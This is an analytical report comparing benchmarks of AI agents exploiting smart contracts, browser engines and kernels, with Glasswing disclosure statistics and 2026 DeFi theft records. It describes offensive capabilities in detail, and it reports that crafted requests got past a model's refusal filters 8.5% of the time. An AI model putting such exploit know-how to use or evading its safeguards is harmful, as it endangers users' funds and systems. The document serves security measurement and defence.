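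The case of the lost races in the table has happened in practice. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developers of either contract. While they were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the calculator flaw, an anonymous stranger rescued it first and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. At least two other parties evidently found the same flaws at about the same time, whether or not they used AI.

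### The 2026 rerun

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the benchmark in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported since 1 January, after all the models' training cutoffs. They tested only Anthropic's models and again allowed eight tries. Mythos Preview robbed all 12 contracts and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Only Mythos Preview robbed the Makina contract, and only it and Claude Opus 4.7 robbed Truebit.

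Cheng and colleagues publish totals but no breakdown by contract, so we can only estimate Truebit's share. The real thief took about $26 million from it in January 2026. If Mythos Preview took a similar amount, Truebit accounted for about three quarters of the $35 million. A model that failed on Truebit could then have earned at most about $9 million, so the runner-up, with roughly $20 million, must have been Opus 4.7.

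This matters for the post's most striking number, the doubling of revenue every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. If Truebit was that large, the slope depends heavily on the date when a model first exploited it. The trend also cannot last, because at that rate revenue would grow about 145,000-fold in a year, turning $35 million into $5 trillion, about 20 times what DeFi held at its peak. The success rate on the 12 cases cannot rise any further anyway, because Mythos Preview solved them all.

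The perfect score deserves more attention than the dollar amounts, even though it comes from only 12 cases. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be well above the 65% that Opus 4.5 reached on its fresh cases. However, the two sets of contracts differ and may not be equally hard.

Anthropic's next models do not extend the series. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, that model is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Claude Opus 5, released in July, is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, according to its own *System Card* (2026). Both cards cover browsers and other ordinary software, but neither includes a smart-contract test. Other companies' models may not be far behind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays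 the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

### EVMbench and 22 fresh thefts

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It covers 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them found in public audit contests. Agents must report the flaws in a body of code, fix them without breaking anything, or use them to drain contracts on a test chain. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, Opus 4.6 was best at detection, with 45.6%, while GPT-5.3-Codex led on repair (41.5%) and exploitation (72.2% of a smaller set). OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now lists 117 flaws and an exploit score of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released just over six months earlier.

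EVMbench concluded that finding flaws was the main obstacle and that exploiting them was comparatively easy. Tests with hints supported this conclusion. GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when it was told which mechanism was broken, and to 95.8% with further hints.

Peng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in March 2026. They collected 22 thefts since mid-February, all after the release of every model they tested. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the team could grade, or 65%. Five agents then tried to rob each of the 22 contracts on a copy of the chain taken one block before the real attack, with up to six hours per contract. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

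The agents spent most of their time reading code and looking up balances without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions. Others did not understand the outside services the contract relied on, or could not put the necessary approvals, loans and trades in the right order.

Peng and colleagues also reran EVMbench's own exploit tasks, and the results suggest that small differences in score mean little. GPT-5.3-Codex originally scored 72.2%, but in the rerun it scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 61.1%. The exploit tasks have only 24 points and most agents attempted them once, so a single lucky find is worth about four percentage points. They reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and acknowledge that such services may not always deliver exactly the model they advertise.

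Some of EVMbench's answer key may also be wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026) examined a sample of the listed flaws and found at least four labelled "high severity" that nobody can exploit. Two of them depend on a subtraction going below zero, but the contracts' version of the programming language cancels the whole transaction if that happens. An agent that correctly ignores such a flaw loses a point. OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can check its objections against the code.

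### Why the results are so far apart

Weaker models cannot explain why Peng and colleagues' agents failed where Xiao and colleagues' agents succeeded. Peng and colleagues tested five models, including Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are all newer than the models that exploited 19 fresh contracts in SCONE-bench. The model probably does matter in the case of Mythos Preview, which exploited a contract that no other Anthropic model could exploit in eight tries.

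The number of attempts explains more of the difference. Peng and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per contract, whereas SCONE-bench allows eight and counts the best. An agent that succeeds in 12% of single attempts will succeed at least once in eight attempts 65% of the time, which was Opus 4.5's score on SCONE-bench. The same agent could therefore score 65% on SCONE-bench and much lower when given one attempt. But even a 12% success rate would have produced about 13 thefts in 110 attempts, and Peng and colleagues saw none.

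The remaining differences are in the tools and the task. In SCONE-bench, the agent starts with the contract's code and balances, a tool for planning trades, and a million coins, so it never needs a flash loan. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the contract's state and arrange the tokens for the attack themselves, and some of their failures came at these steps.

*CyberChainBench* offers a closer comparison. Huang and colleagues built it from 541 real thefts and use 200 of them for the exploit test, scoring each attempt by the share of the original thief's profit that the agent obtains. Like Peng and colleagues, they ran Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It obtained an average of 37.4% of the original profit in half an hour per case, compared with nothing in six hours on Peng and colleagues' 22 fresh thefts.

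The experiments differed in three obvious ways. Huang and colleagues told the agent what type of flaw to exploit and in which function, they gave it a tool that ran each draft exploit and reported the profit, and most of their cases were older. The hint cannot be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.6 had identified 13 of the fresh flaws without one. The age of the cases probably cannot be either, because the stronger Opus 4.7 scored only modestly lower on thefts from 2025 onward (38.8%) than on earlier ones (44.9%).

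The tool that reports profit is therefore a likely explanation. Huang and colleagues observed that agents typically go through many steps without earning anything, then get a small test theft to work and scale it up to the maximum within a few more steps. An agent that gets clear feedback on a small success can build on it, while one that sees only failed transactions may give up, as several did in Peng and colleagues' test. Running the 22 fresh thefts with SCONE-bench's tools and starting balance would test this explanation.

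*EvoPoC* (2026) is further evidence that a model's score depends on the tools and information it is given. The system gives GPT-5 a store of general knowledge about how attacks work, taken from cases outside the test. Without that store, GPT-5 produced no working exploits in 88 cases, including four that the paper classes as later than the model's training data. With the store, it solved all four. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues moved models between general coding tools, detection scores changed by at most five percentage points. Specialised help with attacks appears to matter much more than the choice of coding tool.

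The zero in Peng and colleagues' test thus gives someone defending a contract only limited reassurance, because it shows how general-purpose agents perform on one attempt with ordinary tools. A thief can try again as often as the budget allows, and can write a profit checker once and reuse it on every target.

### Detection, theft and repair compared

The best agent in *CyberChainBench*, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on repair. (One passage in the paper instead names Opus 4.7 as the leader on repair, with 21.3%.) The first two scores can't be used to compare the difficulty of finding and exploiting a flaw, because only the exploit test reveals where the flaw is. Detection is also graded more strictly than in EVMbench. The agent must name both the right function and the right type of flaw, while EVMbench's grader accepts any matching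 description in a written report. This may explain why GPT-5.5's 37.5% is well below the 65% that the older Opus 4.6 achieved on the fresh thefts.

The low repair score is more worrying, and it contradicts EVMbench, in which GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of flaws once it knew the broken mechanism. Because of that result, Peng and colleagues did not test repair separately. In *CyberChainBench*, the agents know the flaw, its location and the exact transactions that exploited it, and they still mostly fail to fix it. A major difference is that EVMbench checks whether a fix breaks anything by running the project's existing tests, while *CyberChainBench* replays real transactions that customers made before the theft. If this explains the gap, developers' tests miss many of the ways people use a contract. The same could easily be true of ordinary software, whose makers also rely on tests before shipping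 a patch.

Price had little to do with performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained 36.6% of the original profits at $0.37 per case, while Opus 4.7 obtained 42.3% at $4.45. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost the most, at $14.92, and obtained only 20.2%. An attacker who pays per attempt would presumably choose DeepSeek, since 12 runs cost about as much as one run of Opus 4.7. In Gervais and Zhou's formula, switching from Opus 4.7 to DeepSeek would cut C by more than 90% and S by only about an eighth, if the same proportions held for agents searching without hints.

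### The distance from a simulator to a live chain

All the exploit benchmarks start with contracts that have a flaw, whereas agents in the live scan found about one flaw per 1,400 contracts. The benchmarks therefore leave out most of a thief's costs. The detection tests also give credit for every real flaw reported without penalizing false alarms. Peng and colleagues point out that an auditor who receives 20 reports, only three of them real, may be worse off than one who receives none.

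The benchmarks choose both the contract and the time of the attack in advance. Peng and colleagues copy the chain one block before the real theft, when the money was there and the attack was known to work. A real attacker also has to work out when to attack, and the timing can greatly change the proceeds. The calculator flaw that was worth $2,500 in October would have brought in nearly $19,000 in June.

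Memorised cases are hard to exclude even when researchers try. Huang and colleagues treat everything from 2025 onwards as later than their models' training data, but OpenZeppelin gives training cutoffs of May 2025 for Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, two of the models in Huang and colleagues' test. Some of the supposedly new cases therefore probably predate the cutoffs, and the drop of a few points that Huang and colleagues measured may understate how much the models had remembered. Memorisation is less likely for the 22 thefts in Peng and colleagues' test, the 12 in the rerun of SCONE-bench and the unknown flaws in the live scan, but these are the smallest samples, with 36 flaws in total.

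In a simulator, no one competes with the agent, watches for unusual withdrawals or stands ready to trigger an emergency stop. EVMbench excludes anything that depends on precise timing, which rules out a race against another thief. *CyberChainBench* consists almost entirely of thefts completed in a single transaction, and such thefts were a minority in Zhou and colleagues' survey. OpenAI also notes that the most widely used contracts have had far more scrutiny than contest code and may be harder to rob.

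Other features of the tests make agents look less dangerous than they are. Researchers stop the agents after 30 or 60 minutes, or after one attempt, and give them whatever general tools are convenient. A thief can let an agent run for a week and concentrate on the few contracts that hold the most money.

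## Controlled experiments on browsers, kernels and libraries

Researchers can score contract exploits in dollars, but for browsers and operating systems they have to measure how much control an exploit gives over another person's machine. Older tests mostly counted a crash as a success. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test whether models can turn a crash into control, which is harder, and very few models do well.

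### 41 flaws in a browser engine

V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Edge and several other browsers. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested agents on 41 V8 flaws that had already been patched. For each flaw, the agent got the vulnerable version, a short description and the patch, so it did not have to find the flaw. It had three attempts, of up to 300 steps each, to write a working exploit.

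Lee and Brumley graded 16 abilities in five tiers. An agent must first reach the flawed code, then trigger the flaw, then control memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier between a web page's objects and the rest of the program's memory. It must then control memory outside the sandbox and finally run code of its own choosing. Automatic checks grade every step, so an agent can't earn a good score just by claiming success. V8 ran with its usual defences on.

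| Model | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside it | Ran its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

The better public models triggered more than half of the flaws, and then the numbers collapse at the edge of the sandbox. In a second run, the agents also got occasional reminders to keep going or wrap up. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws that time, and the two runs together give 21 of 41, according to Cheng and colleagues. No other model ran its own code in either run. GPT-5.5 managed it on one flaw when it worked inside OpenAI's own coding tool. (A week later, Cheng and colleagues put the count for the only other successful model at two.)

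Three attempts at each of the 41 flaws cost about $25,000 in total, or roughly $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos Preview exploited in the main run. That $1,400 is well below the $10,000 Google offers to the first researcher with a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, but about 200 times o3-pro's cost for a contract known to be flawed.

Cheng and colleagues compare full success on this benchmark to taking over one browser tab. Chrome confines its tabs in a further sandbox, so the attacker still needs another flaw to get out, and often one more to take over the operating system. The attacker then has to find something worth stealing on the machine.

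### 898 flaws, with and without defences

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of software. Of its 898 patched flaws, 520 come from 161 widely used programs and libraries, 185 from V8 and 193 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent gets a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to turn these into an exploit that retrieves a protected secret. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

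With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120, GPT-5.4 solved 54 and Opus 4.6 solved 15. These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because many of the flaws do not let an attacker run code. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% do, which would mean Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. Flaws in ordinary software often cannot be exploited. *When Flaws Cascade* (2026), a study of 241 flaws in JavaScript engines, found only 75 with an exploitable proof of concept.

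Mythos Preview captured the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times, but 69 and 90 of those break-ins, respectively, used a flaw other than the intended one. Usually the agent had come across a better flaw nearby. In a few cases it decided that the flaw it had been given was useless and looked for another.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the defences back on. One defence, memory randomization, puts a program's code and data at addresses an attacker can't predict.

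| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and libraries | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.4's exploits fell from 54 to three, and the other four models' fell to zero. Smart contracts have no real counterpart to these defences, because they have no second layer that makes a correct exploit fail.

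The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is modest with the defences off and wide with them on, at least in browsers, which is probably why GPT-5.5 looks so weak in *ExploitBench*. On the kernel the order reverses. It would also be unwise to treat 45 as a ceiling. Each agent had one timed attempt, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well past the two-hour mark when Anthropic gave it six. On the other side, Anthropic ran its own models, and Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. (Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the prompts as identical.)

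### Flaws in live software

Both benchmarks give the agent a known flaw. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software so they could look for unknown flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

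Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the flaws they checked to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), which also covers its other Claude models, showed a running total of 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, who had fixed 629. Anthropic sent more than 3,200 of those reports without outside review, so some will be false alarms.

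That is a fix rate of 12%, up from 6% on 22 May, when *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) showed 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. But over the next five months Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the true fix rate is probably a bit higher.

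Writing the patches doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Companies that used an Anthropic tool with the weaker Opus 4.7 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were repairing their own code. Most open-source reports go to volunteers, who have to understand the report, agree with it, and find time to fix the flaw and release the patch. Several told Anthropic they were badly overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

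The flaws seem to be less serious than Claude's ratings indicate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixes while its dashboard gave 421. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but both of those counts come from Anthropic. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains about the lack of detail and flatly denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do.

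Epoch AI's middle position fits the evidence better. It regards the jump in writing exploits as clear, but can't say how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, and spending on that scale would turn up a lot of flaws with older models too. In curl, a heavily checked library for moving data across networks, Mythos Preview's five reports contained one real flaw, of low severity. Far more flaws were found in Firefox, 271 using Mythos Preview against 22 using Opus 4.6, but Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change both to more capable models and to much better techniques for steering them and filtering their output.

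### The models since spring

*ExploitBench* was a useful benchmark for about four months. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it, meaning that the model had exploited all 41 flaws to run its own code. The flaws and their patches were old enough to be in the training data, so OpenAI assembled 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra managed to run its own code on these far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two zero-days.

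Human experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built a complete chain of exploits, from opening a web page in the browser to running commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several new flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI was assessing its own product and gives no success rates for this part. Still, Astra completed in the laboratory most of the stages needed to turn a browser flaw into a useful attack.

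In an outside test, the security firm Irregular got more modest results from Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15%, 17% and none, respectively.

Anthropic's newer models have also improved. Mythos 5 solved 247 *ExploitGym* tasks with six hours per task, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5.1 as equal to or better than Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests.

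### How far ahead were the contracts?

The timing claim is that agents could attack contracts before they could attack ordinary software. In October 2025, agents found and exploited two previously unknown contract flaws in simulation, for a very small profit. Mythos Preview was exploiting V8 with its defences on by April 2026, or by May counting from the published benchmark, so the lag was six or seven months.

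It depends heavily on what one compares with what, though.

| Ability | Contracts | Ordinary software | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | October 2025 | August 2025 | None |
| Exploiting known flaws, most defences off | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 months |
| Exploiting known flaws, defences on | July 2025 | April 2026 | 9 months |
| Finding an unknown flaw and exploiting it | October 2025 | April to September 2026 | 6 to 11 months |

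The first row uses the US government contest in which AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 real ones that were previously unknown. The contract date for known flaws is A1's, and it appears twice because contracts have no defences to switch on or off. The last row gives a range because it could use either Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already tested on finding and exploiting zero-days when it announced the model, or Astra's complete browser chain.

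All of these dates mark when somebody ran or published a test, and the ability may be older. GPT-5, one of the two models in the October scan, had been on sale since August 2025. The targets also differ greatly in difficulty. An obscure token with a forgotten setting is about as easy to exploit as a contract gets, while V8 is among the hardest targets in ordinary software. It would be fairer to compare the token with a neglected program that has few users and weak defences, and agents may have become able to exploit such programs at about the same time as contracts.

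The result also depends on a single model. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity ability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Without that jump, a model on the trend line would have reached the same level around November 2026, and the lag would be about 13 months instead of six.

Changing the harness (the software and instructions around the model) can also shift the dates. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 V8 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on eight instead of 16. The effect on contracts is at least as large. In Peng and colleagues' March 2026 test, five agents failed at all 110 of their attempted thefts, and by that standard contracts had no lead.

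Comparing the same model's results on contracts and on V8 avoids the problem of dates. Opus 4.7 obtained 42% of the original thieves' profits in *CyberChainBench* when given a hint about the flaw, but it did not manage to run its own code using any of the 41 V8 flaws, even when given the patch. Mythos Preview stole funds from all 12 contracts in the rerun of SCONE-bench but exploited only about half of the V8 flaws, again with the patch. The tests differ in the number of attempts allowed and the tools provided, but gaps this wide suggest that contracts are easier to exploit and that future models will usually be able to exploit them first. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for the lag, but anything from no lag to a little over a year is defensible.

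### When everyone else gets it

Most attackers must wait longer, because developers have restricted the strongest models. Anyone could pay to use the two models that found the contract flaws in October 2025, but Mythos Preview went to selected partners, and OpenAI's default filters blocked every exploit that GPT-5.5 attempted in *ExploitGym*. Filters can fail. When OpenAI tested Astra with requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of them, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5%.

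An attacker can avoid filters entirely by using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an estimate from October 2026 that these models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

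An open model as good as Mythos Preview will probably arrive later than October or November 2026, the estimate from adding a gap of six or seven months to April 2026. If open models instead follow the slower trend that Mythos Preview broke away from, they would reach its level around May or June 2027. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May 2026 that such models would be widely available in six to 12 months, which covers most of the period between these two estimates. For an open model as good as Astra, the same six- or seven-month gap suggests March or April 2027 at the earliest.

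GLM-5.3 still trails Mythos Preview on *ExploitGym*. It completed 130 tasks in six hours, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, while Mythos Preview had completed 157 in two hours. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai was worried enough to hold back the weights for two weeks.

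However, attackers may not need a model that good, because a published fix shows where the flaw was, often before users have received the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had already built exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches and, without seeing the source code, from eight of 21 Windows kernel patches. Delays in fixing a reported flaw and installing the update are therefore more dangerous than they used to be.

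In contracts, by comparison, attackers hardly had to wait for open models to catch up. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, was not far behind the best closed model in *CyberChainBench*. An attacker without special access could therefore attack contracts from October 2025, and can expect a tool like Mythos Preview for ordinary software between October 2026 and June 2027. About half or more of this lag of 12 to 20 months is due to restricted access rather than the difficulty of the software.

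Defenders have this extra time only while the restrictions hold, and maintainers are fixing flaws slowly. Of the flaws Anthropic reported, 4,458 were already waiting to be fixed. If maintainers continue at their May-to-November pace, they will have fixed about 700 more by June 2027.

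## What DeFi theft records show

By October 2025, anyone could pay to use an agent capable of exploiting unknown contract flaws. If thieves used such agents, the records for 2026 should contain more thefts from contracts, and they do. But the extra thefts were mostly small, and most of the stolen money went to thieves who used methods other than exploiting contract flaws.

### Many small exploits, a few enormous thefts

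The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs counted 207 hacks of cryptocurrency projects and companies in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier (*H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, 2026). In 125 of them, the thief exploited a smart contract. Total losses fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million over the same period. The median loss was $219,000, but a few huge thefts raised the average to $4.7 million.

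The largest thefts were mostly infrastructure compromises, in which the thief gets in through keys, staff, suppliers or servers. These compromises made up about 15% of the hacks and 76% of the losses. All other thefts totaled about $233 million. Physical coercion accounted for $24 million of that, so the 125 contract exploits averaged at most $1.7 million each.

Two thefts in April 2026, which investigators blame on North Korea, account for $577 million. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) describes both. In the first, attackers spent about six months deceiving members of the security council of Drift, a trading service, and obtained approvals the members had signed in advance. They then created a fake token, inflated its price and used the approvals to empty Drift's vaults of $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. Drift enforced no delay that would have given anyone time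 to react. Seventeen days later, attackers took $292 million through KelpDAO by feeding false data to the single verifier that approved transfers of its token between chains, and the losses spread to other services. Hacken says a conventional code audit would have caught neither problem.

In Hacken's figures for the second quarter, contract flaws caused 44 of 67 incidents but only $87.7 million of the $764 million in losses, or about 11%. The security firm CertiK uses broader rules and finds almost the same share of losses for the half-year. Its *Hack3D* (2026) attributes 204 of 344 incidents and $151.6 million of the $1.32 billion in losses to flawed code.

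SlowMist, another security firm, logged a typical contract exploit on 28 October. A lending pool wrongly recorded a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed at midnight. The error restored about $1 million of borrowing capacity, and the attacker borrowed the same amount a second time.

The fall in total losses since 2025 is weak evidence of better safety, because the 2025 total was dominated by the theft of $1.45 billion from the exchange Bybit that February. CertiK reports that first-half losses rose by 28% if Bybit is excluded, but this removes the outlier from 2025 while keeping the Drift and KelpDAO thefts in 2026. A fairer comparison excludes the two largest thefts from each first half. The remaining losses rose by 7%, from $690 million in 2025, according to CertiK's *Crypto Losses Surpass $2.47 Billion in H1 2025* (2025), to about $740 million in 2026.

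### The second half of 2026

Hacken counted 107 incidents and $1.18 billion in losses for the third quarter. CertiK's *Security Dashboard* (2026) lists 255 incidents and $1.28 billion in losses, about $400 million of which was later frozen or returned.

Most of the recovered money came from Liquid, a network that runs alongside Bitcoin. In September, attackers used a flaw in Elements, the software that runs the network, to take 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million. They returned $285 million after negotiations, according to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026). Because the flaw was in Elements rather than in a smart contract, this theft resembles an attack on ordinary software more than a contract exploit does.

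The exchange Bitget lost $387.5 million from its wallets, although the attackers did not get its private keys. Bitget covered customers' losses from its protection fund.

On 29 October, thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters' *World's biggest crypto heist* (2026) reports that most of the theft took around 20 minutes, after months of preparation. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's account, which begins in June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the exchange's wallets. They invented a company and put another engineer through several rounds of interviews for a job there, ending with a coding test that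 contained malware. From that engineer's computer, with the help of one of Binance's internal AI tools, they took over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers.

None of this involved a smart contract, and Binance is a company, so the theft does not belong in a count of DeFi losses. It is closer to the 2019 attack on Coinbase. In both, the attackers used patient deception and then moved from one machine to another, but this time they reached the money. They could also move it out quickly, although issuers and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement.

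The Binance theft makes the annual totals almost useless for judging contracts. The security firm PeckShield put losses from January to October at $8.6 billion, with the ten largest thefts accounting for 92.3%. The analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korea was responsible for almost 90% of the year's losses (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

Losses were much lower in November. PeckShield counted 64 major hacks worth $268.8 million, and about half of that came from the hack of a French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). The other 63 hacks averaged a little over $2 million. CertiK's total for the month was $265.8 million, as iFynx's *Crypto Hacks in November 2026* (2026) reports.

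### Why the counts disagree

Firms that track thefts mostly agree on the total amount stolen, because they all count the same few very large thefts. They disagree widely on the number of incidents and whether it is rising. Unchained's *Crypto lost $1.1 billion across 212 exploits in H1 2026* (2026) gives figures from the security firm Blockaid, and The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) adds a DeFi-only count from Quill Audits.

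| Tracker | Incidents, first half of 2026 | Losses | Incidents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | 344 | $1.32 billion | 345 in the first half |
| Blockaid | 212 | $1.1 billion | About 62 in the whole year |
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | 83 in the first half |
| Quill Audits, DeFi only | 87 | $935 million | Not given |

(The Block also quotes Immunefi's figures, but they are identical to TRM's, so they are probably not a separate count.)

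Part of the disagreement comes from scope. CertiK counts scams, physical attacks, and phishing, in which thieves trick people into approving a transfer. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) uses a much narrower dataset of 218 exploits from January 2022 to March 2026, fewer than CertiK records in a typical half-year. Those exploits cost an average of $36 million each, so the dataset evidently leaves out most small thefts.

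Trackers also revise their figures. The monthly counts on CertiK's dashboard add up to 409 incidents for the first half of 2026, compared with 344 in its half-year report. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) describes a tally, evidently CertiK's, that showed 268 incidents for the third quarter on 19 October. By 21 November the dashboard showed 255.

Labels can also mislead. CertiK's dashboard lists $6.41 billion of October's losses under "exploit", a figure that must include Binance. Anyone who took "exploit" to mean a flaw in a contract would conclude that such flaws caused 97% of the month's losses, when their true share was tiny.

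TRM's count rose by 149%, but I doubt that attacks on contracts increased that much. Blockaid's rise is even less believable, since its total for all of 2025 is smaller than TRM's for half of that year, which suggests that Blockaid was missing a lot of thefts then or counting by narrower rules. CertiK's flat total is misleading too, because phishing incidents fell from 132 to 63 while all other incidents rose from 213 to 281, or by 32%.

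2026 also looks less unusual in CertiK's longer series. CertiK counted 255 incidents in the third quarter, 42% more than a year earlier but the same number as in the last quarter of 2024. September and October 2026 had 96 incidents each, fewer than the 104 in January 2025. If phishing remained as low as in the first half of the year, more of the recent incidents were exploits, but the increase was still not dramatic.

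Small thefts are the biggest gap in all these records. The two new flaws that Xiao and colleagues' agents found in live contracts were worth about $2,500 and $1,000. A thief who used cheap agents to empty hundreds of contracts like those might hardly appear in the trackers' figures. PeckShield, for example, counts only major hacks. The records are therefore better evidence against a wave of large AI-driven contract thefts than against a wave of small ones.

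### Old code and other signs of AI

The most suggestive sign is CertiK's report that a growing share of code exploits hit contracts more than a year old. CertiK thinks attackers are systematically going back over old code.

A better search method would produce this pattern. By the time a contract is a year old, thieves have usually exploited the flaws they could find with older methods. When a new tool can find the flaws they missed, all of those contracts become worth searching again.

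AI is not the only possible explanation. The number of old contracts grows every year, which would raise their share of exploits even if attackers got no better at finding flaws. When a thief finds a flaw in code that other projects have copied, an ordinary script can try the same attack on every copy. Neglect also makes old contracts attractive targets. Hacken explains that when a project moves to a new version, it usually removes the old contracts from its website but leaves them running on the chain, sometimes with customers' money inside. Audits, monitoring and bounties then cover only the new version. The exchange Raydium had disabled deposits into its old contracts on its website, but anyone could still call them directly, and an attacker took $1.34 million. Thetanuts lost $2.1 million from an old vault whose code nobody had reviewed since its first audit.

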